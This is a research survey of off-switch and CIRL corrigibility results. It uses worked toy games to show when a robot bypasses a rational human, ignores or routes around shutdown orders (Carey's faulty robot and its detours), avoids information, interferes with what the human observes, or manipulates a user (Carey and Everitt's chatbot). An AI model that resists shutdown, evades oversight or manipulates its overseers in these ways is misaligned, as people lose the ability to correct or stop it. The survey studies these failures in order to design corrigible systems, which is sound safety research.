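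*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that being corrigible, meaning responsive to human control, and being beneficial on balance are logically independent. A robot that always stops when told to can still do harm if nobody tells it to stop. The paper's vigilance condition requires the human to switch the robot off whenever she should expect shutdown to be better than letting it continue. A person who makes mistakes does not always meet that condition, however obedient the robot is.

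Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the robot's action is irreversible. He gives Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

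The running example supports some caution of this kind. Suppose a robot is 95% confident that an action is good, and the human errs 20% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, deferring earns 1.1 points less than acting at once. But if such actions are good only half the time, acting at once is worth −5 and deferring is worth 2, so not deferring loses 7 points. Deferring is therefore better on average if the robot is overconfident to this degree in more than about 14% of such decisions.

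## Is a rational human enough if she knows less than the robot?

A person can choose perfectly given what she knows and still stop a good action because she does not know what it would do. This cannot happen in the 2016 off-switch game, because its rational human always knows what the action is worth to her.

Garber and colleagues study a partially observable off-switch game, in which the human is rational but may not know everything relevant to her choice. They consider the original game's assumption that she knows enough a major limitation, because the off switch matters most with very capable systems, which may know a great deal that their users don't.

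### Old code on a new computer

In the new game, a randomly chosen state of the world determines the action's value. The human and the robot each observe something about that state, possibly different things. The rest works as in the original game, and the human always makes the best decision given what she knows.

In the main example, a person wants a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code written for one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

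| Her computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0 the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she says no. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she says yes. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Both answers are right given what she knows. But if the robot has the code for 1.0, she is wrong every time, because she stops the code on the computer where it would work and allows it on the one where it fails. Waiting is then worth −0.5 on average and running the code at once is worth 1, so the deference incentive Δ is −1.5. If the robot has the code for 2.0, she is right every time and Δ is +2.5.

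The pair does best, earning 7/4 on average, when the robot runs the old code without asking the human and asks her about the new code. So the robot bypasses her half the time, even though it shares her goals and she is perfectly rational. The original theorem is correct, but it covers only a human who can see what the robot sees.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always waits. They also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits. In each case, one player knows everything useful that the other does, so that player can make the decision alone, even without knowing the whole state.

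The original game is an example of the first result, since the human knows her own preferences and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. Under the second result, a fully informed robot never needs to defer, even to a flawless human.

A designer might conclude that deference grows steadily as the human learns more or the robot learns less. It doesn't.

### Why telling her more can make the robot ask less

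A variant of the file game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. Again, only the robot can see the type.

| Her computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of the version number.

1. If the digit is 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If the digit is 2, she allows it.
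2. With code A, waiting is worth 1 to the robot (she allows the +3 and stops the rest) and running it at once is worth 2/3. With code B, waiting is also worth 1 and running it is worth 1/3. So the robot always asks.
3. Now she learns the full version number. On 1.1 the code is worth −2 or +3, an average of +0.5, so she starts allowing it there. On 1.0 she still stops it.
4. For code B this is an improvement, and waiting is now worth 2. For code A it is a change for the worse, because she now allows the −2 and still stops the +1. Waiting with code A falls to 1/3, which is less than the 2/3 from running it.
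5. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B.

The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the robot asks half the time instead of always. (The paper's appendix gives 2/3 for the first payoff, but its figure and the arithmetic give 1.) Learning more improves the human's decisions on average but makes them worse for code A, and the robot can tell the two types of code apart.

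Taking information away from the robot can have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, a robot can try to fix all the bugs in a person's program, but doing so sometimes adds new ones. Only the person knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and only the robot can see whether the program has few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
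| expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| Δ | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |

A novice always accepts the offer, while an expert, who loses 1 point on average, always refuses. The last row shows that the robot should ask when there are few or some bugs and go ahead when there are many, because then even an expert would benefit.

Now suppose the robot can no longer tell the case with some bugs from the case with many. Its Δ for the merged case is the average of +0.5 and −1, which is −0.25, so it goes ahead in both. It asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

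These examples prove that such reversals can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. They also prove that giving either player better information never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach. A designer who informs the human can therefore expect optimal play to produce a result at least as good as before, but can't count on the robot becoming more deferential.

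### What messages change

The obvious remedy is to let the two communicate. If the robot can tell her everything it has observed, it can always wait. In the original file game, she would then know which code the robot has and choose correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. If instead she can tell the robot everything she has observed, it never needs to wait, and the average payoff is also 2.

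A narrow channel is less predictable. In one of the paper's constructions, the robot finds itself in one of three situations, two of them rare with high stakes and one common with low stakes. With no way to send a message, it always asks. With a choice of two messages, it uses them to tell her which of the rare situations it is in, and it handles the common one alone, since asking there would mean reusing one of the messages and blurring what it tells her. The common situation can be as common as one likes, so a single added message can take the robot from always asking to almost never asking. A third message lets it always ask again. (With the payoffs as printed, always asking still ties for best when there are two messages. Raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie, so the result survives.)

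In the original file game, the robot asks only about code for 2.0, so a human who knows its policy learns which code it has from being asked. The strange results also occur with a human who ignores what the question implies, so they don't depend on this signalling. With such a human, giving her more information can also lower the pair's payoff. In one example, they average 1/3 when she can see which of three situations she is in, and 1/2 when she can see only whether it is the worst one.

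A robot could have a reason to keep a rational human less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when she plays optimally. This complicates relying on an off switch, because how well she decides whether to use it depends on information that the robot may control.

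Garber and colleagues argue that it matters whether the robot asks, even if all these policies maximize her payoff, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A robot that skips the question to earn more of the modelled payoff also removes her chance to object on grounds the model leaves out.

### What a well-behaved CIRL robot demands of the human

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask when a CIRL robot shuts down as it should. Their setting is broader because the robot can act before the human decides whether to request shutdown, and so influence the request, and because she can follow any policy, rational or not. They call a robot "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever shutdown is the better option on average, given what the human knows.

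They prove that a CIRL robot is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

| Condition | What it demands of the human |
|---|---|
| The robot knows her values for certain when it decides. | Her behaviour, or other evidence about her, must have revealed them completely. |
| The robot's decision settles whether it shuts down. | Nothing. It demands that the robot has no helpers that keep running after it stops. |
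| She never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better. | She must raise no false alarms, so she must both judge well and know enough. |
| The robot knows everything she has observed. | She can have no private information about the world. |

The human in the file-deletion example is perfectly rational but fails the last two conditions. She stops the old code on version 1.0, where it would have earned 3 points, and only she knows which version she has.

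The result holds because a robot that knows the human's values and has seen everything she has seen can work out whether she ought to request shutdown. If she asks only when shutting down is better for her, a robot that maximizes her utility will shut down when she asks. But it could do this without hearing from her, because it knows everything she knows. By Garber and colleagues' second limiting result, such a robot never needs to wait for her.

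A robot can also shut down whenever it should without doing what the human asks. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she said. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down whenever she would want it to, but if she simply wants to be obeyed, it fails her completely.

A further theorem gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned robot also follows the requests she actually makes:

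- It doesn't shut down in every case.
- Its decision settles whether it shuts down.
- If she might request shutdown, or might fail to request it when she should, then nothing the robot observes lets it rule out that shutdown is better.
- Shutting it down would leave her no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. (Otherwise the robot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.)

These conditions require little judgement from the human but a lot of uncertainty in the robot. They are also hard to reconcile with the earlier four. A robot that is certain of her values and has seen everything she has seen can usually tell for itself whether shutdown is better, so it has little of the uncertainty that would make it defer to her. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

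### A robot that would rather not hear the answer

Neth challenges the off-switch argument's assumptions about the robot. His first objection is that a robot may not value free information, either because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or because it doubts how it will update its beliefs.

One rule for weighting bad outcomes more heavily starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected value uses the probability itself. The following illustrative numbers are not Neth's. The robot is 98% sure that its action is worth +10 rather than −20. The human objects 5% of the time, and four out of five of her objections are mistaken. She misses half of the harmful actions.

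After an objection, the robot would be only 80% sure of its plan. It would value going ahead at −20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8, so it would stop. Before asking, it compares two plans:

- act at once: −20 + 0.98² × 30 ≈ 8.8
- listen, and stop if she objects: −20 + 0.99² × 20 + 0.94² × 10 ≈ 8.4

The robot prefers not to listen. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would go ahead despite an objection, so listening would make no difference to it.

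Neth concedes that it would be reasonable to avoid building risk-sensitive robots, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk themselves and may want a robot acting for them to be the same. He makes a similar point about robots that use ranges of probabilities because nobody can justify exact ones. These robots can also prefer to avoid information.

A robot can also have reason to avoid learning if it doubts that it will update correctly. Neth points out that even approximating an exact update is intractable in general, and that a sufficiently advanced system would know that it can malfunction, as any physical system can. Suppose the 98%-confident robot could learn the true value of its action for free, but would draw the opposite conclusion with probability m. Learning is then worth 9.8 − 10.2m and acting at once is worth 9.4, so the robot should refuse to learn if m is above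 about 4%. A more confident robot would refuse at a lower m.

The objection matters little in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game, where the human's decision takes effect automatically and is always right. Even the risk-averse robot above would wait for a perfectly reliable human, since it would value waiting at 0.98² × 10 ≈ 9.6. The objection matters more when the robot hears her answer and then decides what to do, or when her answer can be wrong. Most real assistants do decide after hearing the answer, and most real people can be wrong, so the theorem avoids the objection only in a narrow range of cases.

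### A robot that cannot be sure what she wants

Neth's other objection assumes that the robot reasons perfectly. Such a robot always values information about the human's preferences, but it may be unsure that her answer reveals them. As his hotel example showed, a small chance of a misleading answer is enough to make a confident robot act without asking.

This drops a premise of the theorem without disputing the proof. A designer might be able to fix a robot that mishears the human, but lying and self-deception are harder to fix, and people sometimes misstate their preferences for strategic reasons.

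Neth doubts that designers could always train the robot to assume that people never mislead it. He also thinks such a robot would be too naive for many jobs. For example, it would play badly at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. People would also be unlikely to trust it with anything critical.

The file-deletion game strengthens this objection by showing that a robot can know a person's preferences perfectly and still misjudge the value of an action. The person in the game is honest and knows her own mind, and the robot hears her correctly. Her answer still misleads the robot about what the old code is worth, because she doesn't know which code she is judging.

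Defenders of CIRL could reply that failures to defer may be very rare. Neth answers that they would have to show this, and that there is no good reason to expect it because people send misleading signals all the time. He presents the difficulty as a dilemma, in which strong assumptions about robots give guarantees that may not apply to real robots, and weak assumptions give hardly any guarantees.

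The dilemma is a sound objection to a guarantee that robots will *always* defer. It is a weaker objection to a conditional guarantee, and there are several in the models. For example, the robot defers if the human's error rate is below a threshold, or if she knows everything useful that the robot knows. But to rely on such conditions, a designer must establish how confident the robot will be, how often people err, and what the human and the robot will each know, all before anyone has used the system.

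Another reply is to constrain the robot rather than rely on its incentives. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that lets a robot pursue its task only within three constraints. The robot must shut down when asked, ensure that the human asks whenever she should, and ensure that shutdown leaves her at least as well off on average as the neutral outcome. This would work even for a robot that placed no value on learning. But the last two constraints refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that would have much less need for an off switch.

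Carey and Everitt therefore look to approximations. For example, the human could watch AI advisers debate the merits of a robot's plan, designers could train the robot to explain the plan's consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help to detect lies. All three would give her more of the knowledge that the rational human in the file-deletion game lacked when deciding.

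## What happens when the robot's model of the human or of her goals is wrong?

A robot can cope with a human's mistakes if it knows how often she makes them, but a robot that misjudges her can make mistakes even when she is doing well.

In the +10/−20 example, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting for a human who errs with probability ε is worth 8 − 12ε. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, so the robot should wait. But if the robot believes she errs 40% of the time, it values waiting at 3.2 and acts at once. This loses her 2.8 points per decision on average, and harmful actions go ahead in 20% of all cases instead of 2%.

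Overestimating the human's reliability does less damage here than underestimating it. If she errs 40% of the time and the robot believes she errs 10% of the time, it waits and earns 3.2 instead of 4. It also sees her decisions, which gives it some chance of noticing its mistake. A robot that acts at once never sees what she would have decided, so nothing in the game corrects its underestimate of her reliability.

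A confident robot may stop deferring to the human if it slightly overestimates how often she errs. At 95% confidence, it defers only if it believes her error rate is at most 9.5%. If she errs 5% of the time but the robot believes she errs 10% of the time, it bypasses her when it should defer.

### Careless or indifferent?

The robot cannot work out the human's reliability from her choices alone. Someone who orders tea half the time and coffee half the time may like both equally, or she may have a strong preference but pay no attention when she orders. *The Veto Variable* notes that inferring both a person's rewards and her rationality from behaviour requires assumptions about how the two relate.

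The formula for a noisily rational human has the same ambiguity. If an action's value is θᵀφ(a), the sum of its features weighted by her preferences θ, she chooses it with probability proportional to exp(θᵀφ(a)/τ), where τ is her noise level. Doubling both θ and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so the robot can't tell from her orders alone whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

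For one kind of robot, this ambiguity turns out to be harmless. Milli and colleagues show this for the robot that ignores its prior and acts on the maximum likelihood estimate of θ. If her true noise level is τ and the robot assumes τ′, its estimate becomes

θ̂′ = (τ′/τ) × θ̂

A robot that assumes twice as much noise as there is will estimate weights twice as large. This doubles its estimated value for every action, so the same action still ranks highest and the robot acts as it would with the right noise level. Maximum-entropy IRL makes the same estimate with the noise level fixed at 1, and Milli and colleagues suggest that it may work well in practice partly because a wrong noise level doesn't change the robot's choice.

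The optimal robot lacks this protection because it also uses a prior, and the noise level determines how far her orders shift the robot's beliefs from that prior. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she prefers tea, and she orders coffee. If she orders the wrong drink 10% of the time, her order multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 9, from 1:4 to 9:4, and the robot should make coffee. If the robot believes that she gets it wrong 30% of the time, the order multiplies the odds by only 7/3, to 7:12, and the robot makes tea. It would make coffee after a second order for it. The maximum likelihood robot ignores the prior and makes coffee after the first order.

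So the policy that is best with a correct model can be worse than a cruder one when the model is wrong. This result covers only a robot that is wrong about how much noise there is in her orders, and it still requires the noise to be of the assumed kind. Someone who orders tea out of habit would mislead both robots. The scale of θ also matters once the robot has to compare her reward with something of known size, such as the penalty for asking her a question. A robot that thinks all her preferences are twice as strong as they are will then ask too often.

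### Features the robot does not know about

A robot can also be wrong about what the human might want. Milli and colleagues test this in their simulation of a human giving orders, where each of the ten actions has ten features. The simulation draws her weights on these features at random at the start, and draws new features for every action in every round. Her noise level is set at 2. The robots estimate her weights by maximum likelihood, but some know only part of the list of features, and others include extra features that she doesn't care about.

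Robots with extra features on their list were more obedient than they would have been with the correct list. They still earned more than a robot that always obeys, and in the long run they gained as much as they would have with the correct list. Robots with features missing from their list were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than they would have by obeying every order.

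In a simple example, a robot can carry a box along a short, medium or long route, and length is the only feature in its model of the human's goals. If she prefers short routes, the short one is best, and if she prefers long routes, the long one is. No weight on length makes the medium route the single best choice. If she orders the medium route because the short one passes a sleeping baby, the robot can only treat her order as a mistake. If its model also included the baby, it could explain the order and would follow it. An irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the floor, gives the robot another way to explain her orders. It will need more orders to learn that she doesn't care about the floor, but until then it tends to do what she says.

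Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure which features matter to include too many rather than too few. This works only if somebody can think of the important feature.

### A test for missing features

An order that fits none of the goals the robot considers possible can mean that she slipped or that the robot's list of goals is incomplete. The first explanation is a reason to trust her less, and the second is a reason for the robot to trust itself less. Milli and colleagues propose a test that looks for the second:

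1. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds (ten in their simulation).
2. For each of those orders, it works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had ever received.
3. It calculates the share of these orders that it would have followed.
4. If the share is close to 1, it starts acting on its own estimate of θ. Otherwise it keeps obeying for good.

The test works because the maximum likelihood robot follows a first order whenever some θ would make that order best. If it would have refused many first orders, the human is probably responding to something the robot cannot represent. In the simulation, robots with missing features earned more with the test than without it, and robots with the full list of features earned the same either way. Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for the optimal robot, whose prior can give it other reasons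 to refuse a first order.

The test is much better at detecting many missing features than a few. A robot that knows only one of the ten features can explain at most two of the ten possible orders, the actions with the most and the least of that feature, so it will usually fail. With nine features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so in this set-up a robot that lacks a single feature would always pass, however much that feature matters to the human.

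### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a more basic mistake, a programming error in the reward function. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ, and the robot learns about it from her orders.

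In 90% of cases the robot has the correct formula. In the other 10%, someone has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54 depending on θ. The robot doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. Carey asks whether the human can give orders in a way that leaves her better off, on average, than having no robot.

In the first scenario she has no off switch, and the answer is no. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, which loses 50 points half the time. These losses occur in 5% of all cases and lower the average by 2.5 points. The other 95% cannot make up for this because none is worth more than 2 points. With the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to her.

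More orders from the human would not help, because the robot can only learn about θ from them, and its error is in its formula. That formula ranks the risky action above the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1, so even complete certainty about θ would not change the robot's choice. When she orders the safe action, the robot concludes that she made a mistake. The theorems that show a benefit from overruling her assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence. This robot's beliefs are wrong and will stay wrong, so those theorems do not apply.

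Carey then adds ways of stopping the robot after it has started on the risky path but before any harm occurs:

| Scenario | What the faulty robot does | Can she come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| She can order a shutdown, and the robot decides whether to comply | ignores the order | no |
| The robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown order | stops | yes |
| The same, but the robot can take a detour on which no shutdown order is possible | takes the detour | no |
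| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | stops, but so does a robot with the correct formula | no, she breaks even |
| The robot gets as much for shutting down as it expects from carrying on, and the detour loses it a little | stays on the main path and stops | yes |
| The same, but the detour gains it a little | takes the detour | no |

In the first of these scenarios, pressing the off switch just gives the robot another order, which it can disobey. The faulty robot expects at least 2 points from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it carries on.

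Forcing the robot to obey works. The human can order the safe action first and then, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order it to stop. She gets 1 point from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot has a reason to avoid the forced shutdown if it can. Its model accounts for occasional human mistakes, and she cannot stop it by mistake if it takes the detour.

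The last two rows use the compensation idea from the earlier work on indifference. Whether it succeeds depends on trivial gains. Carey points out that a robot might find another use for the shutdown button's parts, which would be enough to make the detour worthwhile. A designer could try to compensate the robot so exactly that it never prefers either path, and have it follow the human whenever it is indifferent. It would then be indifferent wherever shutdown was possible and have to follow her every time, so there would be little point in letting it make decisions.

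These are toy games with numbers chosen to make the point, and they don't measure how likely such an error is. They do show that the robot's uncertainty about θ protects the human only against errors that θ can express. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause the same failures.

### What should a shutdown depend on?

Carey also objects to the test for missing features. Suppose that in every round the human chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action. When the robot carries out this merged action, it always does the worse version. During the trial period, it sees her choose the merged action every time, as it predicted. It therefore passes the test, starts acting on its own and does the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order while believing that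 it agrees with her.

The test compares the human's orders with the robot's predictions, so it can detect an error only if the error makes those predictions fail. It therefore misses the errors in Carey's example and in the nine-feature robot.

Carey argues that an off switch should not depend on the rest of the system being correct, because people use it when everything else has failed. A robot that decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order needs a correct reward function, a correct prior and a correct way of telling actions apart. Carey prefers a small, simple module that detects shutdown orders and can override the rest of the system, with code short enough to verify rigorously. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

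The forced shutdown in Carey's second scenario provides the override, and the detours show why an override alone is not enough. Carey thinks a CIRL robot could meet all his requirements, but he does not say how to build one.

### A longer game

A designer can also be wrong about the game. The off-switch result describes a single decision, and a robot that would defer to the human in that case may behave differently when it has more to do afterwards.

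Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, it would comply, because her answer means that the action is harmful. But the robot learns nothing from her answer about the second action, which might be worth +3 or −3 per round with equal probability. Staying on to propose the second action gives it a 50% chance of earning 3 points in each of the remaining 99 rounds, or 148.5 points on average. So the robot stays on, even though the human is rational.

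Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem because it lets her reject one action without ending the game. A rational human will then say "off" only if nothing else the robot could do would be worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to refuse. This works only if she uses "wait" and "off" as the robot expects. If she says "off" when she means "wait", the robot will wrongly conclude that it can do nothing else useful.

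In a longer game, the robot may also ask her to approve a whole plan, which is harder to judge than a single action. Suppose she judges each step correctly 98% of the time, and misjudging any step makes her wrong about the plan. With 20 steps, she is wrong about 33% of the time, which is almost exactly the limit for the robot in the running example. With 21 steps, the robot would do better not to ask.

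A robot that instead asked about each small step, such as picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, would be nearly useless, and any penalty for asking gives it a reason to skip questions, as with Alice's hotel. Small steps can also be harder to judge than large ones. For example, a person who approved a message one bit at a time would not know what she was sending.

The robots in these cases fail fairly mildly. They pause, ask about something else, or take an action they have good reason to think is fine, but they don't take the action the human has just rejected. This is some support for treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since few people would want an assistant that asks permission for everything. But these robots behave acceptably because their beliefs about the human are sound. Carey's faulty robot, by contrast, takes the action that loses 50 points after the human has told it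 not to.

### Leaving room for error

The obvious defence is to have the robot consider more possibilities, including that its own reward function is wrong. Even a small probability of error can be enough to make it obey. Suppose Carey's faulty robot gave a 1% probability to the correct formula, and expected her to give the wrong order once in 200 times, about the highest error rate his robots allow for. Before she says anything, there is roughly a 0.5% chance that the correct formula holds and θ is 1, and roughly a 0.5% chance that she will order the safe action by mistake. If she does order the safe action, the two explanations are about equally likely. The robot then values the risky action at about −11, so it obeys.

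In this game, then, a 1% doubt about the formula removes the whole problem. A robot that also underrates the human needs much more doubt to stay correctable. If it expected her to give a wrong order one time in ten, it would have to start with a doubt of more than 10% before a single order could change its mind.

The calculation works because the list of possibilities includes the actual error. Nobody can list every error in advance, and Carey notes that exact reasoning about all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. Hadfield-Menell largely agreed in an interview with Filan (2021). He described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and said that the inference methods of the time could not handle the kind of uncertainty an advanced system would need to track. He did not expect that building existing systems as solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully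 reduce the existential risk from AI, although he saw other benefits.

Designers can also broaden the robot's model of the human. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, a model that used a player's earlier moves predicted people better than one that used only the current state of the house (for people building alone, the error was 1.89 compared with 2.13). They suggest that including earlier moves lets one model represent a mixture of people with different skill levels. When they paired their assistants with simulated humans that the assistants had not trained with, most still saved the human work without leaving more of the house unfinished. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can still help when its model of the user is wrong. But six of the eight simulated humans came from recordings of the same five people, so the assistants were not tested with the full variety of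 real users.

### Robots that ask about the gap

Recent robotics research tries to make the robot notice which part of its model is weak. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, begin with a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't mind how close the coffee gets to the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

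They give the human a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + ⋯)

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect that. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects her behaviour, so θᵢ = 2 with βᵢ = 0.1 produces the same behaviour as θᵢ = 0.2 with βᵢ = 1. Again the robot can't tell carelessness from indifference, this time for each feature separately.

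The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people who care about a feature tend to keep it steady. To judge whether a feature varies a lot, it compares the demonstrations with simulated paths, some of which optimize the feature and some of which ignore it. Then it tells the human which features it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the new ones for the features it asked about.

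Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm and with people teaching a real one. The robot recovered the true rewards significantly better than when it asked for demonstrations at random or just collected more of them. A robot that can ask for demonstrations can therefore tell whether the human neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, which a robot that only watches cannot do. The method still assumes a list of candidate features that includes the laptop. It finds features that she neglected to demonstrate, whereas Milli's test looks for features missing from the robot's model.

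*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis but requires less of the person. Instead of requesting new demonstrations, the robot shows her pairs of movements chosen to resolve its uncertainty, and she picks the one she prefers. The paper also describes earlier methods in which a robot checks how well any of its hypotheses explains what she did and flags whatever it can't explain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect a robot to react similarly to a move that makes no sense under any goal it knows, such as placing a block far away from the others. It would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

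Doing nothing is sensible when the robot is surprised, at least if inaction is safe. But these methods work only if the robot is surprised or notices that it is unsure, and neither happens in Carey's example of the two merged actions.

### Obeying first, or a separate switch

Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of obedience, which requires less self-knowledge from the robot. Obedience would have prevented the loss in Carey's first scenario, where the human orders the safe action and the faulty robot refuses. The advice assumes that the human's orders are better than the robot's judgement, which may not be true for a toddler or for someone who can't see what the robot sees. It also assumes that the robot understands which action she has ordered, so it fails when the software merges two actions into one.

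Two proposals from 2025 take up Carey's idea of keeping shutdown separate from the robot's other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides the robot's objective into five parts: deferring to the human, preserving her access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The parts have a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. This gives the robot an incentive to preserve the switch even if the task reward has the wrong sign. That incentive was missing from Carey's detour scenarios. But the framework counts the switch as working only if waiting and then hearing "off" would lead to a shutdown, and a robot that misunderstands the effects of its actions could also misjudge whether the switch works.

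The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* works even if the robot's original goal is wrong, but by itself it secures only the first of Carey and Everitt's three requirements, that the robot shuts down when asked. The other two, that the human is informed enough to know when to ask and that the shutdown does no harm, still depend on the original goal. If that goal is wrong, the robot may shut down when asked but leave the human unaware that she should ask.
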